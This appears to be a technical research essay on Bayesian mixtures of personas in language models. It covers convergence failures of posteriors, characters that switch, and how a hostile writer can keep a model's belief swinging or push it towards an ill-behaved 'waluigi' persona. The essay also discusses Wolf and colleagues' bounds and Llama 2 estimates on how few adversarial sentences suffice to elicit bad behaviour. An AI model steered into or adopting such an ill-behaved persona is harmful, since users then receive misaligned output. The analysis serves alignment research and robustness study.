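| 1,000 | 73% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | about 400 |

The leading persona keeps changing forever, even if nobody chooses the text deliberately, because this kind of random walk returns to zero infinitely often. But the changes become rarer. Once A is twelve replies ahead, with a share of 99.2%, the odds are certain to return to even eventually. They have a 50% chance of doing so within about 320 replies, but the average wait is infinite.

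This would be hard to recognise from a single conversation. In about two texts out of five, one persona leads more than 90% of the time, which looks much like lock-in. Ville's inequality does not apply here, because it limits misleading evidence only when one of the listed personas is writing.

In an example from Berk's paper, the posterior stays within the asymptotic carrier but does not converge to anything there. Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models*, give another simple example, in which two normal distributions approximate the truth equally well. They show that Bayesian estimates can then behave quite differently from estimates that pick the best-fitting parameter.

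Exact ties are rare, but a near tie looks like an exact one for a long time. With a source at 50.5%, A gains 0.004 nats per reply on average, and its total gain overtakes the random scatter only after about 10,000 replies. Adding a persona that fits better solves the problem much faster. If the reader also considers a persona with a rate of 50% and gives it a prior weight of one in a thousand, that persona leads after 1,000 replies in about 97% of texts.

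### What "most" means in Freedman's theorem

Adding personas can also cause trouble. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that for a coin or a die, which has finitely many outcomes, the posterior converges on the true probabilities as data accumulate, provided the prior doesn't exclude them. With infinitely many outcomes, the posterior can fail to converge on them even when the prior meets that condition. A persona's distribution over whole replies has infinitely many outcomes because, although a model's vocabulary is finite, replies have no maximum length unless a program imposes one.

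In 1963, David Freedman gave the first famous example of a posterior that converges to the wrong distribution. The true source is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, but the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. If the parameter is the chance that a reply ends after each sentence, the writer's replies average four sentences, but the reader becomes certain that they average one and a third. According to the abstract of Freedman's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, the problem matters when the parameter is fixed but unknown and the prior is just a convenient way to calculate estimates. Someone who believes the parameter was really drawn from the prior can rely on Doob's theorem.

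Such a failure can happen with a simple prior. Half of the prior's weight goes to the short-winded persona, whose replies end after each sentence with probability 3/4. The rest is divided among copies of the true writer, one for each whole number $K$. Copy $K$ has the true writer's habits but never writes more than $K$ sentences in a reply. Copies with large $K$ come arbitrarily close to the true writer, so every neighbourhood of the true writer has some weight. But the true writer eventually exceeds any limit, and each record-length reply rules out all the copies with lower limits.

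Now let the weight of the copy with a limit of $K$ sentences shrink like $e^{-1.5^K}$. The copy with a limit of 20 sentences starts about 3,300 nats behind the short-winded persona. It survives for about 315 replies on average and gains just under 700 nats in that time. Copies with higher limits survive longer but start so much further behind that they never catch up, and the short-winded persona wins with probability 1. Schwartz's theorem doesn't apply, because every copy gives probability zero to something the true writer does, which makes its KL divergence from the true writer infinite.

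In 1965 Freedman proved that such failures are typical in a topological sense. Among all possible pairs of a source and a prior, those for which the posterior converges to the source form a set of the first category, meaning that a countable collection of nowhere dense sets covers it. A set is nowhere dense if every region contains a smaller region that contains no points of the set. Kleijn describes the typical posterior as wandering around, "placing and re-placing mass aimlessly".

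"Most" in this theorem means all but a first-category set, and such a set can still have probability 1. For example, some first-category sets of numbers between 0 and 1 have a total length of 1, so a number drawn at random lands in them with probability 1. Similarly, by Doob's theorem, each prior gives probability 1 to the sources on which it succeeds. Good priors are also easy to find. Diaconis and Freedman report that for the infinite die, any prior can be approximated as closely as one likes by one that works for every source. The method is to choose the probabilities of the first $N$ outcomes freely and then give each later outcome a random fraction of the remaining probability.

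The posterior can fail even when a program can compute both the prior and the source. *Schnorr randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) shows that there is such a pair near any pair of prior and source. The prior in such a pair still succeeds on every source that is random relative to it, meaning that the source passes a certain class of computable statistical tests.

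Kleijn concludes from Freedman's theorem only that a condition on the prior is missing, and notes that Schwartz published one the same year. According to *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025), later theorems usually combine Schwartz's condition with limits on the prior weight of very complex distributions. For personas, the practical question is whether the actual writer has positive weight in the model's mixture. If so, Freedman's examples are not a concern, because Doob's theorem applies. A human user almost certainly has no weight of their own, so the model has to rely on near matches, and the outcome depends on how much weight the good ones have.

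### Reasonable priors that fail

Diaconis and Freedman write that Freedman built the early examples "with malice aforethought", and that Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such priors. Their 1986 paper therefore looks at priors that practising statisticians had proposed. In the main example, each observation is an unknown location $\theta$ plus an error drawn from an unknown symmetric distribution. The prior for $\theta$ is standard normal, and the prior for the error distribution is a symmetrised Dirichlet, a popular flexible choice, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

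For some true error distributions, the estimate of $\theta$ never converges. If the true location is 0, then with a large number of observations the estimate is close to some value $\gamma$ about half of the time and close to $-\gamma$ the other half. The sample mean or median would get the right answer. In these cases the flexible prior ends up treating the errors as if they really followed the Cauchy distribution, so the weight on a location $\theta$ is roughly

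$$\exp\!\Big(-n\,\mathrm{E}\big[\log(1+(X-\theta)^2)\big]\Big).$$

The error distribution that causes trouble has its highest peak at 0 and a smaller peak on each side. The expectation is then lowest at $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$, and which of them leads depends on chance. This is the same tie as between A and B, in a model that looked flexible enough to avoid it. If the true error distribution has a single peak and decreases steadily on both sides, the estimate does converge.

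Diaconis and Freedman had found that a Dirichlet prior mixed with a lump of weight on one particular long-tailed distribution can also be inconsistent. The mixture resembles priors that Harold Jeffreys recommended for testing a specific hypothesis against a vague alternative. It has a more direct counterpart among personas than the previous example, since a model might put a large weight on one sharply defined character and spread the rest thinly over many others.

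*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that Bayesian inference can fail in ordinary regression. In its simplest example, a fair coin is tossed for each data point. If it lands heads, $X$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $Y$ is random noise around zero. If it lands tails, both are exactly zero. The candidate models are polynomial curves of many degrees, each with the same amount of noise everywhere. The best curve is the flat line $Y=0$, and the simplest model, which contains it, has substantial prior weight. Yet as the data accumulate, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predict $Y$ badly.

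The only false assumption is that the noise is constant. Standard Bayesian inference performs very well without the points at zero, even though they look harmless because they lie exactly on the best line. In a related experiment with a single model of high but finite dimension, the posterior eventually converged on the best answer, but it needed far more data than it would have if the model had been correct.

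Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the difference between a mixture of curves and the individual curves in it. Averaging many curves lets the mixture behave in ways no single curve in the model can, such as being confident at zero and uncertain elsewhere. The mixture then assigns the data a higher probability than the best single curve does, so Bayes' rule favors it even though its individual curves are poor.

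A persona mixture can do the same. Suppose the source says "certainly" half of the time, and the reader splits 99% of the prior equally between A and B. The other 1% goes to reciters, personas that each repeat a fixed list of openings forever. Lists of length $m$ together get a fraction $1/(m(m+1))$ of this 1%, split equally among them. A and B each lose 0.020 nats per reply compared with the true source, while the reciters as a group lose almost nothing. After 1,000 replies, the reciters hold most of the posterior in about 87% of texts. Each surviving reciter has predicted every opening correctly so far, and the next reply refutes about half of them. The reader's forecast is correctly close to 50%, but almost all of the belief is in personas that are completely wrong. Shalizi warns about such over-flexible hypotheses and concludes that with a misspecified model, conditions on the prior alone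 don't seem to be enough to guarantee convergence.

#### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

$$w_k(n)\;\propto\; w_k\;p_k(x_{1:n})^{\eta}.$$

At $\eta=1$ this is the usual posterior, and at $\eta=0$ the reader learns nothing. At $\eta=0.4$, each nat of evidence changes the log odds by 0.4 nats.

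Their method, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ from the data. For each observation in order, it measures how badly a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next one on average, and it picks the $\eta$ with the lowest total. The usual Bayesian criterion scores the averaged forecast instead, which hides the problem, and it tends to select an $\eta$ close to 1. The two scores differ little if the posterior has concentrated on hypotheses that agree. In the polynomial example with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, it did hardly worse than standard Bayesian inference. Grünwald and van Ommen add that it is not yet known how often real data cause such failures.

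Slower learning only delays near-certainty. At a fixed rate of 0.4, the log odds of A and B still follow a random walk when the source is at 50%, and near-certainty takes about six times as many replies to develop. The authors also say that standard Bayesian inference is fine for anyone who cares only about the logarithmic score, which measures the probability given to what actually came next. Pre-training optimises this score, so it puts no pressure on a language model to keep its implicit shares on sensible personas as long as the combined forecast is good.

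### Characters that change

So far each persona has kept its habits throughout. Suppose instead that before each reply, the current writer hands over to the other persona with probability 0.01. Let $w_n$ be the reader's probability that A wrote reply $n$, after reading that reply. The probability that A will write the next one is

$$u_{n+1} = 0.99\,w_n + 0.01\,(1-w_n) = 0.01+0.98\,w_n,$$

and after reading it the reader updates in the usual way:

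$$\frac{w_{n+1}}{1-w_{n+1}} = \frac{u_{n+1}}{1-u_{n+1}}\times\frac{p_A(x_{n+1})}{p_B(x_{n+1})}.$$

Since $w_n$ lies between 0 and 1, $u_{n+1}$ lies between 0.01 and 0.99, so the reader can't be more than 99% sure who will write the next reply, however long and consistent the text has been. The log odds before that reply are at most 4.6 nats, and each opening other than "certainly" removes 0.405 nats. Twelve contrary replies would therefore be enough on their own to bring the odds back to even, but the possibility of a handover between replies also pulls the odds towards even, so nine are always enough. If the persona were fixed, 10,000 typical replies from A would build up 811 nats, and undoing them would take 2,000 contrary replies.

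When the evidence is as weak as a single opening word, the reader's confidence in A stays below the 99% limit. If every reply opens with "certainly", confidence in A for the next reply levels off at 97%. In typical text from A, only six in ten replies open that way, and the average gain per reply cancels the average loss from possible handovers at odds of about 8.5 to 1 (89%). The reader's confidence therefore keeps fluctuating and is often below 90%.

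A reader who wrongly assumes a fixed persona does much worse on such text. The two personas take turns and each write about half of it, so in the long run "certainly" opens 50% of the replies, which favors neither persona. But each persona writes about 100 replies in a row on average, so the count of "certainly" strays further from half than the count of heads in fair coin flips would. After 10,000 replies, this reader is more than 99% sure of one persona in 96% of texts, but is right about the current writer only slightly more often than a coin flip would be.

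The rates need not be equal. If stories turn good characters bad more often than bad characters good, a model that has learned from stories should predict the same in a chat. Suppose A turns into B with probability 0.01 per reply and B turns back with probability 0.001. The reader can then be at most 99% sure of A but up to 99.9% sure of B, and without further evidence expects B to be writing 91% of the time. This would produce something like the lopsided drift that Nardo conjectured, except that the villain could still turn good again.

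Language models follow at least some features of a text as they change. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama-3.1 model after each sentence of a story how happy or sad the story was. The model's ratings reversed when the hero's fortunes did.

### Does the prior contain "for ever"?

The discussion of Nardo's conjecture also raised a more basic objection to the fixed-persona picture. The argument that the luigi may win permanently assumes that the prior gives some weight to a character who behaves like a luigi forever. But a language model produces text one token at a time, so it is natural to describe its habits as a rule for what comes next after each history. A prior that seems broad when described this way may give no weight to any permanent character.

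The objection is arithmetically sound. If a model always leaves at least a 0.1% chance that the next reply will break character, the probability that it stays in character for 1,000 replies is at most 37%, and the probability that it does so forever is zero. To have a positive probability of staying in character forever, the chance of a break must shrink fast enough, as the in-character text grows, that the chances across all replies add up to a finite total. A chance of $1/n^2$ at reply $n$ shrinks fast enough, but $1/n$ does not. A finite context window normally prevents the chance from shrinking this way, as it did for the luigi.

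The chance of a break can shrink if the reader learns from the text how often characters change. Suppose the reader starts with a uniform prior over all handover rates from 0 to 1, and the text shows clearly that A wrote each of the first $n$ replies. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of a handover before the next reply is then $1/(n+1)$. Suppose another reader gives half of the prior to characters who never change and the other half to this uniform prior. For that reader the probability is $1/(n+1)^2$. After 10,000 loyal replies, the possible priors compare as follows, with the reversal cost counted in contrary openings:

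| What the prior allows | Chance of a handover before the next reply | Chance that A also writes the next 10,000 | Contrary openings needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handovers | 0 | 100% | at least 2,000 |
| Handovers at a known rate of 1% | 1% | practically 0 | at most 12 |
| Handovers at an unknown rate | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | about 23 |
| Half no handovers, half unknown rate | 1 in 100 million | 99.995% | about 46 |

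In the last row, the share of the persona "A for ever" tends to 1 on loyal text, so this is lock-in in the strict sense. But the number of contrary openings needed for a reversal grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Ten times as much loyal text adds about eleven openings, whereas with no handovers it would multiply the number by ten. The contrary replies only have to make it more likely that A has just handed over than that A is still writing and producing unusual replies, so they don't have to outweigh all the earlier evidence for A.

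If the writer changes from time to time, the first unmistakable change rules out the characters who never change. The reader's estimate of how often the writer changes then approaches the true rate. If that rate is 1%, the reader's confidence about the next reply is again limited to about 99%, however much text came before.

Whether a long text makes a persona hard to dislodge therefore depends heavily on how much weight the model gives to characters who change. Pre-training text contains some evidence about this: an encyclopedia article normally keeps one voice, while a novel or a forum thread has several. But every document ends, so the training data can't distinguish a character who never changes from one who changes less than once per document.

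## Can a hostile writer keep the belief from settling?

A writer can keep a Bayesian reader's belief moving indefinitely by choosing each word to count against whichever persona is currently most probable. This works as long as the personas keep predicting different text and none of them rules out the text the writer uses. The convergence theorems don't contradict this, because they assume that the text is drawn at random from some source.

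### Why "with probability 1" doesn't cover chosen text

A result that holds with probability 1 can still fail on a set of infinite texts whose total probability is zero. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* uses the term "failure set" for the texts that don't lead a reader to the truth about a hypothesis. A source that draws its text at random has zero probability of producing one of these texts, but a writer who chooses the text can try to produce one.

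No finite text can show that this is happening. Persona A opens 60% of its replies with "certainly" and persona B opens 40% that way, but both give every finite series of openings a nonzero probability. QuantEcon calls this local absolute continuity, a weaker condition than the one Blackwell and Dubins require. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (Leike and Hutter, 2014) illustrates the difference with two similar sources, with rates of two thirds and one third. Only the long-run rate completely separates such sources. If the rate of "certainly" settles at 50%, or never settles, the infinite text is typical of neither A nor B, although each finite part of it could have come from either.

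Belot (2013), a philosopher, considers a reader who sees a binary sequence one digit at a time and judges whether it encodes a rational number, which means that the digits eventually repeat. Whatever the reader's prior, there is a rich infinite family of sequences on which the belief doesn't converge to the truth, because every finite sequence has both repeating and non-repeating continuations. If at some point no continuation of one kind could convince the reader, the belief fails on all continuations of that kind. Otherwise, a writer can forever alternate between repeating stretches that push the belief in "rational" above 90% and patternless stretches that push it below 10%.

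Belot objects that Bayesian readers can't admit how common such failures are. *Pride and Probability* explains that the sequences on which a reader succeeds can form a topologically small set, in the sense of Freedman's theorem, even though the reader must give that set probability 1. In a topologically typical series of openings, the running share of "certainly" keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and the log odds of A and B swing without limit. Critics reply that anyone who took this kind of typicality as a guide would need extreme beliefs about long-run frequencies. The dispute doesn't matter to a hostile writer, who needs only one text from the failure set.

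Huttegger and colleagues identify the individual texts on which weak merging is guaranteed for every computable reader whose initial beliefs are close enough to the source. They are the texts that obey all of a certain class of computable statistical laws for that source. A text that swings the belief between A and B fails even a simple law of this kind, because its rate of "certainly" doesn't converge to 60% or 40%.

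### When the swings can go on for ever

Suppose that A's share is 10% and B's is 90%. Each "certainly" multiplies A's odds by 1.5, so eleven in a row raise A's share to 90.6%. Eleven other openings bring it back to exactly 10%. Each swing takes eleven openings however long the text already is, so the writer can repeat the cycle indefinitely. If a source instead picks openings at random, with a 50% chance of "certainly" each time, the lead changes less and less often.

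The same thing can happen with longer lists of personas. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the leading persona's forecast for the next token and the combined forecast of all the others. By definition, there is a set of tokens to which the others give a total probability $d$ higher than the leader does. The leader's probability for the set is then at most $1-d$ times theirs, so at least one token in it satisfies

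$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{others}}(x)}{p_{\text{leader}}(x)} \ge -\ln(1-d) \ge d.$$

That token counts against the leader by at least $d$ nats. By the same argument with the roles swapped, another token counts in the leader's favour by at least as much. If $d$ stays above some fixed minimum along the chosen text, the writer can lower the share of any leader below 1 until another persona leads, and then do the same to that persona. No persona's share then tends to 1.

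The writer could also keep the reader undecided instead of swinging the belief from side to side. Alternating "certainly" with other openings would hold A and B near even odds indefinitely.

#### The cost of a reversal

Typical text from a persona builds up evidence slowly because much of it counts against that persona. A hostile writer can use only the words that count most for the rival. Starting from even odds, after $n$ typical replies from persona $a$, the number of contrary replies needed to bring the odds back to even is about

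$$n\times\frac{D(p_a\,\|\,p_b)}{\max_x \ln\dfrac{p_b(x)}{p_a(x)}}.$$

For A and B this is $n/5$. In 500 typical replies from A, about 300 open with "certainly" and 200 don't, so 100 contrary openings cancel the lead.

The ratio can be very different for other personas. Consider again the polite persona who insults the reader once in a million replies and the rude one who does so once in ten:

| Who wrote the first 500 replies | Evidence for that persona | Contrary replies needed to reach even odds |
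|---|---|---|
| A (60% "certainly"), against B | 41 nats | 100 |
| The polite persona, against the rude one | 53 nats | 5 insults |
| The rude persona, against the polite one | 528 nats | about 5,000 polite replies |

This is the asymmetry behind Nardo's waluigi argument. It favors neither persona when the model writes all the text, but it matters a great deal when someone else chooses the text. A few insults can undo the effect of a long polite conversation, but once the rude persona has become the more likely one, it is very hard to reverse that with politeness alone.

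A limited context window further reduces the number of contrary openings the writer needs, because old evidence drops out as the writer adds new text. If the window holds 200 replies and A has given 500 typical ones, only the last 200 remain in view. About 33 contrary openings are then enough, if the model treats each window as the start of a text.

### What stops the swings

A statement that one persona could never make rules that persona out. In Andreas's encyclopedia, for example, a writer can strengthen the belief in an A-type author with any number of A propositions, but a single B proposition permanently reverses it.

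The swings also stop if the differences between the personas fade fast enough, but this takes faster fading than it takes to keep randomly drawn text from revealing its writer. Suppose again that the gap between A's and B's rates of "certainly" is $0.2/m$ at reply $m$. On text drawn from A or B, the belief settles because the average evidence per reply is proportional to the square of the gap, and the squares have a finite sum. But an opening chosen by a hostile writer provides evidence proportional to the gap itself, about $0.4/m$ nats, and these amounts add up without limit. Starting from even odds, the hostile writer can raise the probability of A to 90% by reply 134, lower it to 10% by about reply 8 million, and raise it to 90% again by about reply 470 billion. Each further swing multiplies the length of the text by about 59,000, so the belief never settles, although the later swings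 need more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

With a gap of $0.2/m^2$, all the chosen evidence adds up to about 0.66 nats. If the odds start even, no writer can then push A's share above 66%.

#### When the model's replies push back

In a chat, the model writes part of the text, and its replies tend to support the more probable persona. For the "certainly" pair, a reply drawn from the mixture when A's share is $w$ adds on average $(2w-1)\times 0.081$ nats to A's log odds. If the user and the model take turns and the user wants to bring A down from 90% to 10%, the replies tend to slow the change until the odds are even. After that, they mostly come from B and speed it up. The two effects nearly cancel, so the change still takes about eleven messages on average.

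A hostile user can't keep the belief from locking in if the model writes much more than the user does. When A is almost certain, five typical replies cancel one contrary opening. If the model writes six or more replies for each opening that the user chooses, the average evidence favours whichever persona has a large lead, even if the user always opposes it. Chance fluctuations will eventually give one persona a lead that it never loses.

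### Wolf and colleagues' bounds in terms of log odds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply this kind of reasoning to the safety of chatbots. They split a model's distribution into an ill-behaved component with prior weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved component with weight $1-\alpha$. A scoring function rates the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Suppose that the ill-behaved component's average score stays at or below some negative value $\gamma$, whatever text comes first. Their main theorem states that some text exists after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, and that this text needs no more than

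$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

sentences. Here $\beta$ is a lower limit on the average evidence per sentence that the ill-behaved component's own text gives in its favour.

In log odds, the component starts about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ nats behind. Contrary text must make up this deficit and then build a lead of $\ln(4/\varepsilon)$ nats, at which point the other component hardly affects the score. The amount of text needed depends on the prior weight only through its logarithm. If training makes the ill-behaved component a million times rarer, the deficit grows by 13.8 nats, or 0.7 sentences at 20 nats per sentence.

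Aligned text that comes first raises the cost in proportion to its length. If the well-behaved component has written $m$ sentences, each adds at most $\beta'$ nats in its own favour on average. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over those sentences, a sufficient length is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\Big)+\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,m+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}}+1,$$

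where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the evidence per sentence. The square-root term allows for aligned text that happens to be more persuasive than average. In a conversation, the model's own replies take the place of the aligned opening, and the user's text must outweigh them turn by turn. The bound therefore gives a user no guarantee of success if the messages are too short compared with the replies.

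Some developers have a model write several replies and keep only the best. Wolf and colleagues show that choosing the best of $N$ adds at most $\ln N/\beta$ sentences to the bound, because a bad reply is kept only if all $N$ are bad. With a thousand replies and $\beta$ at 20 nats per sentence, this adds at most about a third of a sentence.

#### What the theorems assume

The two-way split adds no restriction by itself, since any mixture can be grouped into two parts. The assumption about $\beta$ is much stronger. It requires the ill-behaved component's text to keep providing, on average, at least $\beta$ nats of evidence per sentence against the well-behaved component, however long the text becomes. But the well-behaved component is itself a mixture of many characters, and some of them might behave badly for a long time and then recant. Suppose one such character copies the ill-behaved component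 exactly and continues beyond sentence $n$ with probability proportional to $1/n$. The total evidence against the well-behaved component then grows no faster than $\ln n$, and the guaranteed length could grow like a power of $1/\alpha$ instead of logarithmically.

Wolf and colleagues partly relax this condition. Their argument still works if the average evidence per sentence falls as $\beta/n^{\eta}$ with $\eta$ below 1, but the text must be longer. At $\eta=1/2$, for example, the required length grows with the square of the prior deficit.

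The theorems require the ill-behaved component to score below zero on average after any opening, which excludes characters like the swindler, who is honest until the moment of betrayal. The results for aligned openings and conversations also require every bad sentence to be more likely under the ill-behaved component, whatever came before it. A novelist or a content moderator who quotes abuse may not fit this assumption. The score covers only the next sentence, so the theorems don't rule out the model correcting itself later in the same reply.

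#### The estimates for Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues estimated rough values using Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. For the trait they call agreeableness, they compared the 13-billion-parameter chat version with a copy fine-tuned to show the opposite trait. Their estimates were about 20 nats per sentence for $\beta$, 30 for $\beta'$ and 50 for $\sigma^2$. In a separate experiment, they estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ at about three sentences, close to the length at which the chat model's behaviour changed. An aligning instruction delayed the change by only about one sentence. The replies then fell into two types, some bad and some trying to avoid bad behaviour. A mixture would be expected to produce this split, whereas a single persona that gradually got worse would more naturally produce replies in between.

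If we assume these values are accurate and allow a 10% margin for both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, ten earlier aligned sentences raise the sufficient length from about 3 sentences to about 23, and a hundred raise it to about 165. These are upper limits, and a much shorter text may be enough.

The estimates are not very consistent. Wolf and colleagues give a range of 18 to 30 nats for $\ln(1/\alpha)$ across the traits they tested. Divided by their ratio of three sentences, this is only 6 to 10 nats per sentence, well below 20. They also report ratios of $\beta'$ to $\beta$ between 2 and 3 in one place and 1.5 in another. More importantly, the fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in for the ill-behaved component, since nobody knows how to extract a component from a model. The copy learned from short, uniform statements, so some of the measured evidence may come from their format rather than the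 trait.

Other tests on the Llama family are compatible with a split but don't establish it. A simple classifier using the network's internal state could tell desirable from undesirable statements with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 traits. This shows that the network represents the distinction, but not that its distribution over text consists of two fixed components.

The estimated $\beta$ was about five times smaller for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish. In log odds, the deficit would grow but each contrary sentence would count for more, so the effects would partly cancel. They leave this open, and results from models several generations old can't answer it for current ones.

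### What no choice of text can do

Some guarantees hold for every text, including text that someone chose with full knowledge of the mixture. One of them concerns total log loss, the sum of $-\ln p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})$ over the tokens, which is large when a forecast gives low probability to what actually comes next. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives it from the fact behind Solomonoff's bound, that the mixture gives every text at least $w_k$ times persona $k$'s probability. Taking logarithms gives

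$$-\ln p(x_{1:n}) \le -\ln p_k(x_{1:n}) + \ln\frac{1}{w_k}.$$

Unlike Solomonoff's bound, this inequality holds for every text, not just on average, and no matter who is writing. If A and B start with equal weight, the mixture's total log loss is never more than 0.69 nats above that of the better of the two, however many times a hostile writer swings the belief.

Over a full cycle of 22 replies, the mixture loses 15.7 nats, the same as A or B alone. The reader is confident of the wrong persona at the start of each swing, but its belief soon shifts to the right one and it predicts the rest of the swing well, so the gains and losses cancel exactly over the cycle.

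The guarantee only compares the mixture with the personas on the list. A writer who always chooses the kind of opening to which the mixture gives the lower probability makes the mixture lose at least 0.69 nats per reply, or 6,931 nats after 10,000 replies. The inequality then implies that A and B do almost as badly or worse, so no persona on the list would have done much better. The guarantee also doesn't limit how the model behaves. When B's share is 90%, nine in ten replies drawn from the mixture are B's, whatever the total loss.

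#### How likely are large swings?

Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if A is the persona behind the text, and the reader will always buy or sell it at the current posterior share. A gambler who buys at 10 cents or less and sells at 90 cents or more multiplies their money by at least nine on every upward swing, so after $k$ upward swings they have at least $9^k$ times their original stake. This holds for every text that contains the swings, wherever the text came from.

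If the text really is a random draw from the reader's own mixture, however, these bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying a stake by $9^k$ is at most $1/9^k$. This gives a form of Lester Dubins's upcrossing inequality from 1962, which Leike and Hutter state for any nonnegative martingale. For a posterior share that starts at $w$,

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ upward swings from 10\% to 90\%}) \le \Big(\frac{1}{9}\Big)^{k}\min\Big(\frac{w}{0.1},\,1\Big).$$

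Five such swings therefore have a probability of at most 1 in 59,049. *Optional Stopping for Superhedging Supermartingales* (2026) proves a version of the inequality that does not use probabilities. It applies to individual paths, such as sequences of market prices, where many swings are "unlikely" only in a sense based on trading.

The gambler can also profit from the downward swings by betting against A. Ernest Davis proved a tighter bound in 2013 that accounts for both directions. As Leike and Hutter report it, the probability of at least $2k$ alternating changes of 80 percentage points or more is at most $(1/9)^{2k}$, so the probability of ten or more is at most 1 in 3.5 billion. They also show that the expected number of alternating changes of at least $\alpha$ is no more than $1/\alpha$, so even over an infinite text, a reader should expect at most ten such changes of ten percentage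 points or more.

A text that swings many times is thus strong evidence that none of the listed personas wrote it. Bayes' rule can use this evidence only if the list includes some alternative, such as a persona that writes like A for eleven replies, then like B for eleven, and so on. On text that follows this pattern, the changeable persona gains about 4.5 nats per cycle over both A and B. Even if its prior weight is one in a million, its share of the belief reaches 98% after four cycles, or 88 replies. The odds between A and B still swing, but hardly any belief is left on either. To keep the belief unsettled, the writer now also has to write text that counts as evidence against the changeable persona.

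These bounds assume a fixed persona. If another writer can take over partway through the text, the probability that A is writing the current reply is not a martingale, and it can swing any number of times without anything improbable happening.

The bounds also allow endless small swings. Leike and Hutter construct pairs of sources for which the likelihood ratio keeps crossing 1 forever, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even though one of them is writing the text. Their construction requires that the text never become almost entirely predictable and that the swings shrink fast enough for their sizes to have a finite sum. With equal prior weights, both shares then approach one half while the leader keeps changing. If an experiment recorded only which persona was ahead, the belief would appear never to settle, even though the shares converge.

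## Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

The theorems describe a reader who starts with a fixed mixture and applies Bayes' rule exactly, but the design of a neural network doesn't guarantee that it will do this. The idea that language models come close goes back to Xie and colleagues, whose theorem appeared earlier as an example of convergence on dependent text. They used the idea to explain in-context learning, in which the context changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. A network has to infer a document's hidden concept to predict the document well, and on their account it does the same when a prompt lists examples of a task.

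The proof extends the argument for a finite list of personas. The distinguishability condition makes each rival concept's average log likelihood ratio per example negative in the long run, so the rivals' contributions go to zero.

Their experiments partly support the account. Networks trained on documents from a single concept, or on random transitions between tokens, did not improve as the prompt grew longer, so a mixture of concepts in the training data seems to matter. Other results don't follow from the theory. Networks with 12 and 16 layers predicted the training distribution equally well, but one answered 81% of prompts correctly and the other 85%. A recurrent network, which is an older type, predicted slightly less well but answered 96% correctly. Prompts of this kind are very improbable as documents, so a good fit to the training text is weak evidence of how a network will process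 them.

### What can be tested in a real model

Researchers can't read the posterior shares of a real model directly, but they can check some consequences of Bayes' rule. The simplest check uses data from a known source, such as a coin. An experimenter calculates the forecast an ideal reader would make after each toss and compares it with the model's forecast. The result depends on the prior the experimenter gives the ideal reader, but it depends less on that prior as the data accumulate.

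Testing whether order matters requires no such choice. Observations are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1929 that, under mild conditions, every exchangeable source is a mixture of sources that produce independent observations. So if a model's probabilities for such data never depend on the order, the model behaves like a Bayesian reader with some prior. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) measures departures from this by swapping two observations and taking the total variation distance between the forecasts before and after the swap.

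In most writing, order matters. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that order can carry information when someone chooses examples in response to earlier ones, or when their source changes over time. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shuffled the earlier trials of psychological experiments 50 times and measured how much the predicted response changed. Fine-tuned models were sensitive to order in a task where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer, but largely insensitive in a task where order was irrelevant.

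The martingale property gives another check. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain it with a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported their results. Suppose a model invents results for patients 51 to 99 and then forecasts patient 100. Averaged over many such inventions, this forecast should equal its original forecast for patient 51:

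$$p(z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n}) = p(z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every } k.$$

The invented results contain no outside information, so they should not move the forecast on average. This is the martingale property, which also holds when a mixture generates its own text. For the "certainly" personas, the forecast is 40% plus 20 percentage points times A's share, so the forecast is a martingale exactly when the share is.

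### Forecasts that drift on self-written data

Falck and colleagues applied this test to models current in 2023, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and in some experiments GPT-4. Each model read 50 coin flips and continued the sequence. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of an ideal reader; GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 further flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

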